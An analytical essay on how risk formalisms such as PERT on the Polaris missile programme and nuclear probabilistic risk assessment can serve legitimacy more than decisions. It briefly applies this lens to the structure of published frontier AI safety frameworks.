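# When risk formalisms serve legitimacy more than decisions, and what this means for AI safety frameworks

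## What it means for a risk method to serve legitimacy

Organisations that build or run dangerous, expensive or uncertain things usually describe the uncertainty in a standard form. A weapons programme keeps a chart of its schedule, a nuclear operator calculates the probability of an accident, and a bank estimates how much it could lose in a day. Since 2023, AI companies have published the levels of model ability at which they promise to take further precautions. Each of these is a risk formalism, a codified procedure for stating how risky something is or how closely it is keeping to schedule. Such procedures usually include numbers, thresholds or a fixed document structure.

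A manager who sees from a chart that one component is running three months late can move engineers to it. The chart can also serve legitimacy if the manager shows it to officials from the funding ministry, who may be impressed by its detail and leave the programme alone. Harvey Sapolsky, who wrote a history of the US Navy's Polaris missile programme, found that its famous scheduling method, PERT, worked mainly by impressing outsiders like these.

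Moving the engineers is a decision use of the chart, meaning that the formalism's result changes, or could have changed, what the organisation does. Hanging it in the briefing room is a legitimacy use, meaning that the organisation adopts or displays the formalism so that outsiders accept the organisation or its decisions. *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) defines legitimacy as meeting society's expectations about how an organisation should be built, what it should do and say, and what it should produce. The outsiders who matter most are those with the power to interfere, such as legislators, regulators, investors and courts.

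A No Smoking sign shows the difference between decision use and legitimacy use. Meyer and Rowan (1977) point out in *Institutionalized Organizations* that a firm needs such signs whether or not anyone enforces them, because without them it could be charged with negligence and, at worst, the state could close its building. The same sign can have a decision use, when a smoker reads it and goes outside, and a legitimacy use, when a fire inspector sees it and passes the building. If the caretaker renews the sign every January while everyone smokes underneath it, the renewal has become a ritual, a formalism that people carry out regularly although its result doesn't affect what they do. The gap between the rule and the smoking is an example of decoupling, the sociologists' word for a gap between an organisation's formal procedures and its actual work.

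### Why organisations adopt structures they do not follow

Meyer and Rowan, two sociologists at Stanford, started from evidence that efficient coordination cannot be the whole reason why organisations have departments, written programmes and formal procedures. The standard account in their field, which goes back to Max Weber, held that these structures spread because they are the most efficient way to coordinate complicated work. But researchers who went into organisations kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody implemented and evaluations too vague to control anything, which suggested that formal structure often fails to coordinate the work.

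Meyer and Rowan start with the beliefs that modern societies share about how a competent organisation pursues a given purpose, such as that a large employer should have a personnel department, or that a firm with an investment plan should have economic forecasts. They call these beliefs rationalised myths. The beliefs are myths in the sense that people assume the practice is the proper technical means without checking whether it works in the case at hand, though the beliefs may be true. Law, professional training and public opinion also support the practice, so no single organisation can drop it at will. An organisation that adopts the practice looks prudent and finds it easier to raise money and keep its supporters. One that omits it looks negligent and faces higher insurance premiums, legal liability and lost funding. An organisation's survival therefore depends partly on adopting such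 practices, whether or not they improve its product.

The example closest to risk analysis is the econometric forecast. It helps win over investors and, for defence contractors, the government customer, even if nobody in the firm reads, understands or believes it. After a failure, managers can also use it to show that they proceeded prudently.

Conforming to rules can, however, interfere with an organisation's work. General rules don't fit every case, so a government-mandated curriculum may not suit a particular class. Rules from different sources also contradict one another. An organisation that enforced all of them strictly would get less done, and close inspection would only document the inconsistencies. So organisations keep the formal structure and let staff work things out informally. Managers delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely and collect little data on results (hospitals,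 according to Meyer and Rowan, try to ignore information on cure rates). Accrediting bodies and boards of trustees help sustain this arrangement because they are more comfortable accepting a credential at face value than investigating it.

Meyer and Rowan call the confidence that ceremony generates "in no way fraudulent", since people who have publicly committed themselves to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make it work. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall. They also thought some organisations more prone to decoupling than others. Customers can inspect a car, so a car maker's performance counts for a good deal, but conformity counts for more in a school, whose output is much harder to inspect. The safety of a system that has not yet failed is surely among the hardest outputs to appraise, which is the main reason to expect the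 theory to apply to risk methods. But the article is theoretical. It uses cases as illustrations and closes by proposing tests, such as whether banks lend more to firms whose plans come with econometric projections. It gives a reason to look for decoupling in a particular organisation, but no evidence that it is there.

### Why people collect information they do not use

In a 1981 article on information as symbol and signal, Martha Feldman and James March observed people who ask for reports in organisations gathering information after they had decided, leaving relevant information unused, asking for more before they had exhausted what they had, and collecting information that had no bearing on the choice. All four behaviours violate what decision theory prescribes. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a blog essay on their article, sets out the reasons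 they gave.

Organizations leave much of the information they collect unused, partly because people can absorb only so much and much of what they receive is irrelevant. Incentives matter more. The department that gathers data is rarely the one that uses it, and its staff tend to care about volume. Managers know that others will judge their decisions with hindsight, so they collect material on every outcome they can think of. Departments competing over a decision slant their reports and their rivals do the same, so information accumulates but becomes less reliable, until the decision-maker discounts all of it. There is also a symbolic motive. Where people equate a good decision with an informed one, collecting a lot of information signals competence, almost regardless of what the information is.

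Meyer and Rowan did not explain why a sensible individual would keep using a useless formalism when no superior has told them to impress outsiders. A risk manager who fears being judged in hindsight has a personal reason to commission one more analysis.

The same article also notes that organisations collect a great deal of information simply to keep watch, for instance on sales against targets or on hours worked, and that most of it leads to no action because nothing is wrong. Counting this as ritual would be a mistake. A smoke detector that has never gone off is still doing its job, and a risk number that has never crossed its limit may be too. This is why the definition of decision use includes results that *could have* changed what the organisation did. But this also makes decision use hard to establish, because it requires showing what the organisation would have done if the number had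 been different. Legitimacy use is easier to document because it leaves behind briefings and press releases.

### Why distrust produces numbers

The best-known explanation of why displays of competence so often take the form of a calculation comes from the historian Theodore Porter. His book *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that quantification matters most where elites are weak, private negotiation looks suspect and trust is scarce, although people commonly see it as a mark of powerful experts or an attempt to imitate physics. Members of a close-knit group can rely on one another's judgement, but people who must convince strangers or opponents need rules that look impersonal. Porter's later article *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) describes quantification as "a technology of distance".

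In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures alone often mislead and that the public would do better to rely on an accountant's professional judgement. Regulators wanted standard categories because they feared that investors would lose confidence in company accounts. The regulators largely won, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. Porter suggests defining an elite as those who may exercise discretion over matters of public interest. By that definition, the accountants' adherence to routine was a sign of weakness.

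The fuller case is the use of cost-benefit analysis by the US Army Corps of Engineers, the agency responsible for navigation and flood-control works. Early in the twentieth century, according to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, others usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority alone, and it had little need to standardise its methods. In 1936 Congress required by law that the Corps find benefits greater than costs before a flood-control project could go ahead. Spending on water projects rose sharply in the same years, and opposition rose with it. Electricity companies disliked public dams and railways disliked canals, so both sent representatives to congressional hearings, which had until then been cosy. They made the Corps explain its sampling, its freight forecasts and its assumptions about interest rates. They won few battles, Porter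 writes, but they made it very difficult for the Corps to defend its discretion.

Rival agencies did more damage. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build the same large dam. Under a presidential directive, the choice between them depended on the balance of flood-control and irrigation benefits, but each agency had its own method of calculation, and the results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted for more than a decade. The agencies tried to reconcile their methods through negotiation. When that failed, they had to look for a foundation in economic theory, and they brought in academic economists. Engineers had practised the technique first, as Porter (2007) notes in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political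 Problem*.

In this case, outside pressure made the agency's method stricter and reduced its freedom, whereas Meyer and Rowan would lead one to expect an agency under such pressure to keep its numbers for show and shield its real decisions from them. The difference is probably that the railways and the Bureau of Reclamation had both a motive to find errors and the expertise to do it, while an accrediting body has little to gain from finding that a procedure is hollow. Adopting a method to satisfy critics can thus constrain an agency, provided that the critics keep checking the work. Even then the constraint is imperfect. Porter observes that accountants hide many judgements beneath apparently routine computation, and that tax advisers look for loopholes in every new tax rule.

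### When inspectors check the system of control

Such hostile experts are scarce, and most outside scrutiny takes the form of audit. In *The Audit Society* (1999), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing in Britain and North America had spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. He attributes this growth to political demands for accountability. Outside inspectors can seldom judge an activity itself, so the organisation formalises it and the inspectors check the formal system. For example, an inspector who cannot tell whether a lesson was good can still check that the school has a procedure for reviewing lessons.

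The same substitution happens after disasters. Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, gives two British examples. The cattle disease BSE came to be treated as a problem of farm management systems, and the murders committed by the doctor Harold Shipman as a problem of registering and monitoring doctors. Some regulators also build the substitution into their own work. Under "risk-based regulation", they rate an organisation with a good internal control system as low risk and inspect it more lightly. This directly rewards organisations for having a presentable system, and Power warns that such systems may suggest more control over events than anyone has.

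Power also separates two kinds of risk that the same document can address. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation when this comes out. Power argues that professions, insurers and governments have shifted their effort towards secondary risk since the mid-1990s. Power (2008), *Organized Uncertainty*, concludes more broadly that the rise of risk management has more to do with accountability and legitimacy than with real dangers. The 2004 text is a lecture, and it supports the distinction better than the general shift, because it relies on examples and a reading of trends and does not measure how much effort organisations spend on either kind of risk.

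One of Power's examples shows why an organisation cannot ignore the secondary kind. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, an old oil-storage installation, at sea. Calculations showed that this was the least environmentally harmful option, but Shell failed to explain that to the public or to interest groups. A campaign against the company led to boycotts of its petrol stations, particularly in Germany, and to financial loss. Power concedes that managing reputation is entirely rational for companies whose assets consist largely of their reputation.

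### Three uses of expert knowledge

So far, legitimacy use has meant both winning an argument and looking like the sort of organisation that ought to have the last word. The political scientist Christina Boswell separates the two. Boswell's book *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* starts with government research. In the early 2000s the British civil service spent about £1.4 billion a year on policy-related research, yet governments often adopt policies at odds with research they commissioned. The usual explanations are that voters want something else, that officials lack the time to digest the findings, or that researchers write about the wrong things. These may explain why officials ignore research, but not why they keep paying for it.

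Boswell distinguishes three uses of knowledge. Officials can use it to solve problems and so improve what their organisation does. Boswell includes here what the sociologist Carol Weiss called "enlightenment", in which research gradually changes how officials see an issue. They can also use knowledge to back a position they have already taken, which Weiss and others likened to "ammunition". Finally, they can use it to show that they are competent to decide, whatever they then decide. A study can back a position only if its findings support that position, but an organisation can look competent just by being seen to have the study.

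Boswell expects organisations judged by their results to use knowledge to solve problems, and those judged by their statements and decisions to use it to show competence. Using knowledge to back a position becomes attractive when a policy is contested and the opposing sides accept technical evidence as the way to settle the dispute. These uses need not be cynical, since displaying expertise can be an unexamined habit. Boswell proposes outward signs for distinguishing the uses, such as how keenly an organisation publicises its research, and applies the scheme to the European Commission's work on immigration. The case was deliberately chosen to favour finding symbolic use, because the directorate was far removed from the effects of its policies and member states constantly challenged it. It can show that symbolic use is possible, as Boswell acknowledges, but it provides little evidence of how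 common such use is.

One document can serve all three uses. An engineer might use a cost-benefit report on a proposed dam to compare two sites, while the agency's director quotes the same figures against a rival agency that wants the river. A member of the funding committee, without reading the appendix, might conclude that people who write such reports must know how to build dams. The report has no single real purpose, because different people use it for different things at the same time, and the balance among these uses can shift over the years. We therefore can't infer that an organisation ignored a method just because it showed the method off.

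The same caution applies to recent criticism of risk assessment in AI. In *Beyond the Triplet*, a paper for a conference of risk engineers, Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) argue that where consequences are highly uncertain, a risk assessment may help to promote a system despite its potential for harm. They also argue that the risk task forces and "ethics watchdogs" that AI companies announce may amount to a façade of safety-consciousness. The mechanism is plausible and fits Meyer and Rowan's account. But Troxell and colleagues argue from general considerations and do not examine any AI company's decisions, and they grant that quantitative methods have helped engineers to build safer systems.

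### What a frontier AI safety framework contains

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy for handling severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A typical framework starts from threats, which are plausible ways a model could lead to a catastrophe. The most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The company then runs evaluations to test what a model can do. It tries to draw out the model's full ability, since a weak test would make the model look safer than it is. It compares the results with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the framework calls for further safeguards or a decision. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold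 in biology if it can give meaningful help to people with only basic technical training in creating a known biological threat.

Safeguards are measures against misuse, theft or misbehaviour of the model. They include limits on what users can get it to do and security for its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run it. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for withholding a model from release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. A framework also needs a named decision-maker or reviewing body to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. On paper, this is a rule for making decisions, and California law now obliges large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. How tightly the rule binds depends on its wording.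 xAI relies on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility". American accountants asked for much the same discretion in the 1930s and did not get it. All twelve companies also provide for revising their own frameworks.

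## PERT and the Polaris missile programme

PERT came out of a US Navy office that had to build a nuclear missile quickly and keep its funding. In November 1955 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Navy's most senior officer, ordered the creation of a Special Projects Office to develop Polaris, a ballistic missile that a submerged submarine could launch. Rear Admiral William Raborn led the office. Polaris needed compact solid-fuel motors, which were still immature, and Burke wanted to cut every possible week from the schedule. *From Technical Solution to Managerial Transformation* (Chao, 2026), a student paper based partly on the Navy's oral histories, cites an estimate that some 250 prime contractors and 9,000 subcontractors were working on Polaris by 1961.

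The office also had to defend itself in Washington. The Army and the Air Force had their own missile programmes, comptrollers and auditors could question the office's spending, and Congress could refuse its budget. Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, studied how the programme's supporters dealt with these threats. According to Pryce's (2011) review of the book in *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List*, the supporters presented Polaris as different from anything their rivals offered, brought possible opponents into its leadership, and gave up short-term gains to keep long-term support. They also adopted management techniques, most famously PERT, that appeared to show unique competence, so that outsiders would leave them free to run the programme.

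### What its designers wanted PERT to do

Before PERT, the office followed its contractors' progress on charts in a room it called the Management Center. Staff updated the charts every week, and the director used them in weekly briefings to decide where to intervene. In January 1958 a team from the office, the consultancy Booz Allen & Hamilton and the missile contractor Lockheed began work on a better way to track progress. They called the project the Program Evaluation Research Task, and the initials later stood for Program Evaluation and Review Technique.

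The Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) lists faults in the charts. Many milestones used words such as "evaluate" or "test", which left wide latitude in judging when a contractor had reached them. Some contractors measured their progress against other milestones. A subsystem could appear "in good shape" because it had missed only a minor milestone, even if that delay would later hold up something important. Nobody had a diagram showing which events depended on which.

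The team estimated that the full programme might involve 5,000 events or more, so it designed the method to run on a computer. The team promised consistent planning across the project, faster reporting, and automatic warning of the trouble that a failure in one area would cause in others. It also wrote that a good evaluation process is useful for the action it leads to and not for the facts it discloses, a standard PERT could meet only if it affected decisions.

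### How the method works

A planner first draws the project as a network. Each circle is an event, a moment that everyone can recognise, such as the delivery of a motor casing. Each arrow is an activity, the work between one event and the next. An event happens only when every activity leading into it is complete.

An interviewer then asks the engineers who will do the work for three estimates of how long each activity will take:

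- *a*, the optimistic time, which they have almost no hope of beating
- *m*, the most likely time
- *b*, the pessimistic time, which perhaps one in a hundred similar activities might need, leaving aside disasters such as wrecks and unusual strikes

The team preferred to ask engineers because it distrusted the dates in contracts. Those dates reflected haste and other pressures, and they did not indicate uncertainty.

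Two formulas turn the three estimates into an expected time and a standard deviation, which measures how far the actual time is likely to stray from the expected one:

expected time = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

standard deviation = (*b* − *a*) / 6

Suppose an engineer thinks designing a motor will most likely take 6 weeks, but could take as little as 4 or as much as 14. The expected time is (4 + 24 + 14) / 6 = 7 weeks, and the standard deviation is (14 − 4) / 6 = 1.67 weeks. The expected time is a week longer than the most likely time because the work could finish up to 8 weeks later than that, but at most 2 weeks earlier.

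The formula for the standard deviation comes from a rule of thumb that a single-peaked distribution has a standard deviation of roughly one-sixth of its range. For the expected time, the team assumed that durations follow a beta distribution, a family of curves that have fixed end points and can lean to either side. Calculating the exact mean required solving a cubic equation for every activity, so the team used a linear approximation instead. This puts the expected time one-third of the way from the most likely time to the middle of the range. In the motor example, the most likely time is 6 weeks and the middle of the range is 9, so the expected time is 7. The team had no data to support any of this. It wrote that "intuition" had dictated the choice of the beta curve and that one-third seemed reasonable, and it planned to adjust the fraction as records of actual times accumulated.

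The computer then adds up the times along each path through the network. Suppose a flight test needs both a motor and a guidance unit. After the 7 weeks of design, the motor needs a trial firing with estimates of 6, 9 and 12 weeks, so the firing has an expected time of 9 weeks and a standard deviation of 1. The guidance unit has estimates of 10, 13 and 16 weeks, so its expected time is 13 weeks. The motor path takes 16 weeks in all. It is the critical path, the one with the longest expected time, and any delay on it delays the flight test. The guidance unit has 3 weeks of slack, so a manager might move some of its engineers to the motor.

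PERT also gives the probability of meeting a date. If activities are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up. For the motor path the sum is 2.78 + 1 = 3.78, so the standard deviation of the whole path is the square root of 3.78, or 1.94 weeks. If the total follows a normal curve, the test has about an 85% chance of taking place by week 18. In the Navy team's illustrative network, the final event was due in week 82 but expected in week 92, which left a 5% chance of meeting the schedule. Managers in that position could add resources, accept lower performance or choose a later date. If they chose a later date, the team suggested one with a 25% to 50% chance of being met.

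### Why the calculated dates came out too early

The guidance unit hardly affects the date in this example because it is likely to be ready weeks before the motor. But suppose both paths had an expected time of 16 weeks and the flight test were scheduled for week 16. Each path would have a 50% chance of being on time. The test needs both, so if the paths are independent, its chance of being on time is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. PERT would give 50% because it follows only the longest path into an event.

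The error grows with the number of paths. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US government's audit office, gives an example in which each path has a 60% chance of being on time. Two such paths have a 36% chance of both being on time, and three have a 22% chance. The guidance also cites a Coast Guard ship whose delivery milestone had 57 activities converging on it.

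The Navy team knew about this bias. An appendix to its report considers two parallel activities, each with an expected time of 12 months and a standard deviation of one month. On average, both will be complete after about 12.5 months, but PERT gives 12. The team guessed that the bias might be a couple of months for a real event. It kept the shortcut because an exact calculation looked too demanding for the computer it wanted to use, and because the critical path still showed which delays mattered most.

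The damage could be much greater. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* (1966) describes a project whose manager would have thought the chances of finishing on time very good when they were very poor. Simulation corrects this bias by repeatedly drawing a random duration for every activity and counting how often the project finishes on time. But it can't correct bad estimates. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, found no evidence that anyone had successfully tested PERT's statistics on field data. They examined nine projects with records of both estimated and actual times. Eight would have missed a deadline they had a 90% chance of meeting under PERT's assumptions, mainly because the estimates were consistently optimistic.

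An over-optimistic date misleads a manager who plans by it, but an official who shows it to a congressional committee faces no consequences until the date arrives. The bias alone doesn't settle whether PERT was useful on Polaris, because a manager can use the critical path to decide where to send engineers even if the probability printed beside it is wrong.

### Who used the results

*It's time to Replace Project Management and PERT*, a personal blog post by O'Hara, reports that the Navy sponsored Sapolsky's study and gave full access to the Polaris team. Laufer and Russell, two writers on project management, quote the study's interview findings. None of the contractor executives said they had used data from the original PERT system. Many thought the Navy's technical officers and engineers had, but the officers and engineers denied it and named the programme evaluators. Staff in Plans and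 Programs, the division that ran the Management Center, thought it was the Navy's representatives at the contractors' plants, who said it must have been someone else.

The denial from Plans and Programs is harder to dismiss than those from engineers, who may not like to credit a reporting system. Plans and Programs was responsible for evaluating progress, so its staff had more reason than anyone to say they had used the Navy's celebrated evaluation method. Their memories, like the engineers', could be wrong.

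Sapolsky concludes that PERT had nothing directly to do with the technical success of Polaris. The office's technical managers resisted it at first, but their resistance faded when they realised "what the Admiral wanted was the facade, not the substance of adoption." MIT's summary of Sapolsky's book is milder, and describes PERT as being as much a protection against interference as an effective management tool. PERT remained a formal requirement well after the first missile. In October 1965 the Navy Special Projects Office (1965) was still instructing everyone involved in weapon development, contracting or reporting to learn its PERT documents, and telling branch heads to supply the instruction to their contractors.

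The managers had other ways of knowing how the work was going. *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management* (Enright, Hamilton and Lehrer, 1990) describes a visit Hamilton made to the Polaris office to see whether PERT was worth copying, when he worked for MITRE, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. Somebody there explained that PERT was not much help in managing the project, because the hands-on managers already knew their plans, schedules and problems, but that it was exceptionally valuable for presenting the programme to Congress. This is a recollection from decades later, but it comes from outside Sapolsky's interviews and agrees with them. Chao notes that Raborn also set up a Progress Analysis Branch to check official reports against actual progress. Pryce reads Sapolsky's book as attributing the programme's success to its perceived strategic importance, the competence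 of the office, and a technical plan that did not depend on a fundamental advance.

The office worked hard to promote PERT. Raborn and the office's publicists called it "the first management tool of the nuclear and computer age". In January 1960 the Navy's own magazine ran an article titled *SP Plus PERT Gave Polaris Its Spurt* (SP stood for Special Projects). When the first missile flew later that year, the press covered PERT almost as heavily as the launch. The project-management scholar Peter Morris, whom Laufer and Russell quote, finds considerable evidence that the office deliberately oversold the method to hold off Congress and other critics.

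Hamilton's account suggests that this worked because the charts made the managers appear in control of every detail, which made their requests for money look reasonable. According to Sapolsky, the office won its battles for funds and priority, and comptrollers and auditors did not interfere. For that purpose, "It mattered not whether the parts of the system functioned or even existed", provided the right people believed in them for long enough.

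### How PERT spread

Other organisations adopted PERT before anyone had established what it had done for Polaris. An IBM manual, *PERT A Dynamic Project Planning and Control Method*, records that by 1961 parts of the Air Force, the Army, other government agencies and private industry were using it. By 1964 nearly 1,000 books and articles had been written about PERT.

MITRE's *Study of Methods for Evaluation of the PERT/Cost Management System* (1964) counted 23 Air Force programmes that used PERT, with a procurement value of roughly $21 billion. It noted that people generally considered PERT an "unqualified success" on Polaris, but its author knew of no carefully planned independent evaluation. The Air Force had run into serious difficulties with PERT on at least four programmes, including the Minuteman missile, although apparent successes outnumbered apparent failures.

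In June 1962 the Secretary of Defense endorsed PERT/COST, which added budgets to PERT's schedule network, for all the military services. This happened partly because of rivalry between the services. The Air Force did not want to come second to the Navy and had developed its own version, so the Defense Department decided to have each service run a trial and then adopt the best version. As Hamilton remembers it in the interview by Enright and colleagues, MITRE was still working out how to evaluate the trials when the department declared PERT/COST a great success and told large programmes to use it. A 1964 directive, described in Hayya's *PERT and Procurement Policy* (1966), made PERT/COST mandatory for development projects above $25 million and production projects above $100 million.

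Acquisition Talk's *The myth of PERT* (2019) reproduces a 1962 conversation about PERT between David Bell, head of the federal Bureau of the Budget, and Congressman Chet Holifield. On the blog's reading, Bell assumed that officials made the real decisions before a contractor drew its network, and that the network only set out the steps those decisions implied. The Navy team had instead wanted a method that would prompt new decisions as the work went on.

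Contractors adapted to the requirement. Enright, a former planner at the aircraft and missile company Martin, recalls that the firm tried to set its internal milestones well ahead of its contract dates. It did not want the government to see that margin, so it had to show officials a PERT plan tied to the contract dates. Air Force programme managers looked for waivers. According to a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Effects of performance management systems* (2019), contractors under later cost and schedule rules managed the work with their own system and ran a second, "façade" system because the defence contract required it. The government paid more and received inadequate data. Polaris had used PERT to impress outside officials, and officials elsewhere now demanded the same display from their contractors.

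Later managers may also have drawn the wrong lesson from Polaris. In *Lost Roots*, Lenfle and Loch contrast the phased, tightly controlled approach of modern project management with how its founding projects actually worked. Lloyd (2013), summarising their argument in *Lost Roots of Project Management*, names Polaris as one of those projects.

### What PERT may have contributed

Some people did plan with networks. *The history of modern project management* (Archibald, 1987) describes adopting a computerised network plan for Polaris work, based on what was then known of PERT. The Navy team's first trial may also have influenced decisions. In March 1958 the team drew a network of 160 events for the missile's propulsion unit and calculated that one of them would fall in late January 1959. By the team's July report, the contractor and the office had taken remedial action, and the team thought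 the forecast had undoubtedly changed. It is unclear whether the calculation prompted the action.

Sapolsky's interviews could also have missed a real benefit. The executives said they had not used the *data* from PERT, but Enright and Hamilton thought much of its value came from drawing the network, which forced planners to think through what depended on what. Hamilton considered PERT more valuable for planning the work than for controlling it afterwards. Lehrer, who had worked at General Electric, recalled that it helped get everyone on a project to be open with one another. An engineer who discovered a missing test while drawing the network, and never looked at a printout again, could truthfully have told Sapolsky that the data had been of no use.

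Hayya's survey of the industry supports this more favourable view, though not for Polaris itself. Hayya interviewed managers and officials and then collected 97 questionnaires, including replies from firms that together did 80% of American defence and aerospace business in 1963. The interviews indicated that the original scheduling method had "generally proved its worth" in solving scheduling problems and caused firms few difficulties. PERT/COST met more resistance because it forced firms to change their accounting. Many in the industry still doubted PERT's value to their own firms, and Hayya had concentrated on firms already using it.

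The claim that PERT made Polaris faster is weaker. Chao credits the method with accelerating the programme, and cites a reported saving of 20–25% in development time and delivery of the first missile in July 1960, three years early. But PERT's first phase ended only in July 1958, and the second began by applying it to selected subsystems. PERT therefore had about two years to affect the delivery date, in a programme that already had high priority and modest technical aims. Laufer and Russell quote another critic, Stout, who objected that people had inferred PERT's value simply from its use in a successful project.

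Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, accepts Sapolsky's finding that PERT never played its advertised role, and asks why project management researchers had ignored that finding for so long. But Engwall also describes three useful functions that planning tools can have.

One function of a plan is coordination. The plan acts as a "boundary object", something that different groups can share while each uses it for its own purposes. A shipyard and a motor manufacturer may care about different parts of a Polaris network, but both can find on it the date when the missile must fit the submarine. Another function is political, because a credible plan builds legitimacy and trust. The last is cognitive, because a plan helps people treat an uncertain future as predictable. The Navy had to design the submarine before the missile was finished, so people had to commit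 to work that made sense only if the missile arrived. A detailed schedule could help them do so even if its dates were wrong, although too much confidence in those dates would have left them badly prepared for a delay.

### Whether the display sheltered good work

PERT's political use may have helped the missile succeed. Outside reviews take up engineers' time, and a hostile reviewer can delay funding or force a change of plan. If PERT persuaded auditors and members of Congress to stay away, the engineers had more time and freedom to build the missile. On this argument, the charts contributed to Polaris although nobody used them to manage it, and Sapolsky was partly serious when he remarked that they gave the office "a truly effective management system".

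Sapolsky's study and Hamilton's recollection both indicate that PERT impressed outsiders, but the benefit to the programme is less certain, because neither source measures how much time the engineers saved or what the auditors would have found. Raborn's office could do without some outside scrutiny because it was competent and checked its contractors' progress by other means. An incompetent office with equally impressive charts would have had the same protection, and its failures would have taken longer to discover. Other programmes later bore some of the burden, when the government required their contractors to maintain systems that they did not use.

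Polaris is a single case, and Sapolsky chose it because it had succeeded. It is enough to refute the assumption that an organisation must be using a method to manage its work if it advertises that method, and to show that a method can be valuable to an organisation whose managers ignore its results. But one case can't establish how often either happens, or whether Polaris would have been completed later without PERT. That would require comparing similar programmes that differed mainly in their use of the method. MITRE faced the same problem in 1964, when the Air Force asked it to evaluate PERT/COST. It found no comparable cases and too few programmes for statistics, and it could not separate the merits of the system from the ability of the managers who used it. It concluded that the only feasible approach for the time being was to send out a carefully prepared questionnaire.

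## Probabilistic risk assessment in American nuclear regulation

Inspecting a reactor doesn't show how likely it is to melt down, whereas a Polaris engineer who doubted the charts could visit the contractor and look at the missile. Decades without an accident don't establish that likelihood either. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for calculating how often accidents will happen and how much harm they will do. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, paid for the first full study in the 1970s, partly to reassure a distrustful public. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), disowned the study's summary in 1979 but later built the method into its decisions.

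### How the calculation works

Analysts draw two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system the plant would then need, depending on whether that system works. Every path ends in either a safe shutdown or damage to the reactor core. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to its causes. If the system fails only when two parts both fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities of failure. If either part's failure is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is a good approximation when they are small.

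Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling about once in a hundred years, a frequency of 0.01 a year. It has two backup pumps, either of which could cool the core alone, and each fails 1% of the time when needed. In the fault tree, "no backup cooling" occurs only if both pumps fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Multiplying this by the frequency of the initiating event gives 0.000001 a year, or one case of core damage in a million years.

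That multiplication assumes the pumps fail independently. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history published by the NRC, gives the example of two pumps that both fail because someone has maintained them incorrectly. Suppose 5% of pump failures strike both pumps at once:

- the chance of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005
- the chance of two separate failures is 0.0095 × 0.0095 = 0.00009
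- the frequency of core damage is 0.01 × 0.00059 = 5.9 in a million years

The result is about six times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared failures. A third identical pump would hardly help if the same maintenance error could disable all three, but a pump with a different design and power supply might help a great deal. An engineer can learn this from the calculation even if the 5% is a rough guess.

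The plant's core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all identified sequences that end in core damage, so it leaves out any sequence that nobody thought of.

### Why the AEC wanted a number

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) traces the AEC's interest in probabilistic risk assessment to an embarrassing 1957 report, WASH-740. In it, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for Congress that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The AEC polled experts and put the likelihood at around one in a million a year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. According to Bartel, some experts refused to give a number because doing so would lend credence to the idea that anyone could. Opponents of nuclear power quoted the report for years.

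In 1964 the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked for an update, expecting better news. But reactors had grown, and the new worst case was perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC hired a contractor to estimate the probability of an accident. One estimate, based on scarce operating records, showed only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would still allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another relied partly on judgement and ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

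Probability became harder to avoid after 1966. Until then, designers had counted on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity whatever happened to the reactor. Reviewers then realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through it. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that the industry then had to argue that a severe accident was possible but too improbable to make reactors unsafe. Manufacturers produced estimates that supported this argument. General Electric put the chance of one dangerous failure, in which a reactor does not shut down after a routine disturbance, at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in three countries put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, complained of "fake probabilities".

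By the early 1970s outsiders were pressing the AEC to justify itself. Senator Mike Gravel asked for the unpublished update, a court ordered the agency to consider more hazards in its environmental statements, and the new Environmental Protection Agency asked why those statements left out the worst accidents. The AEC commissioned a calculation, much as Porter's account of distrusted agencies would predict. In March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to plan it. Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

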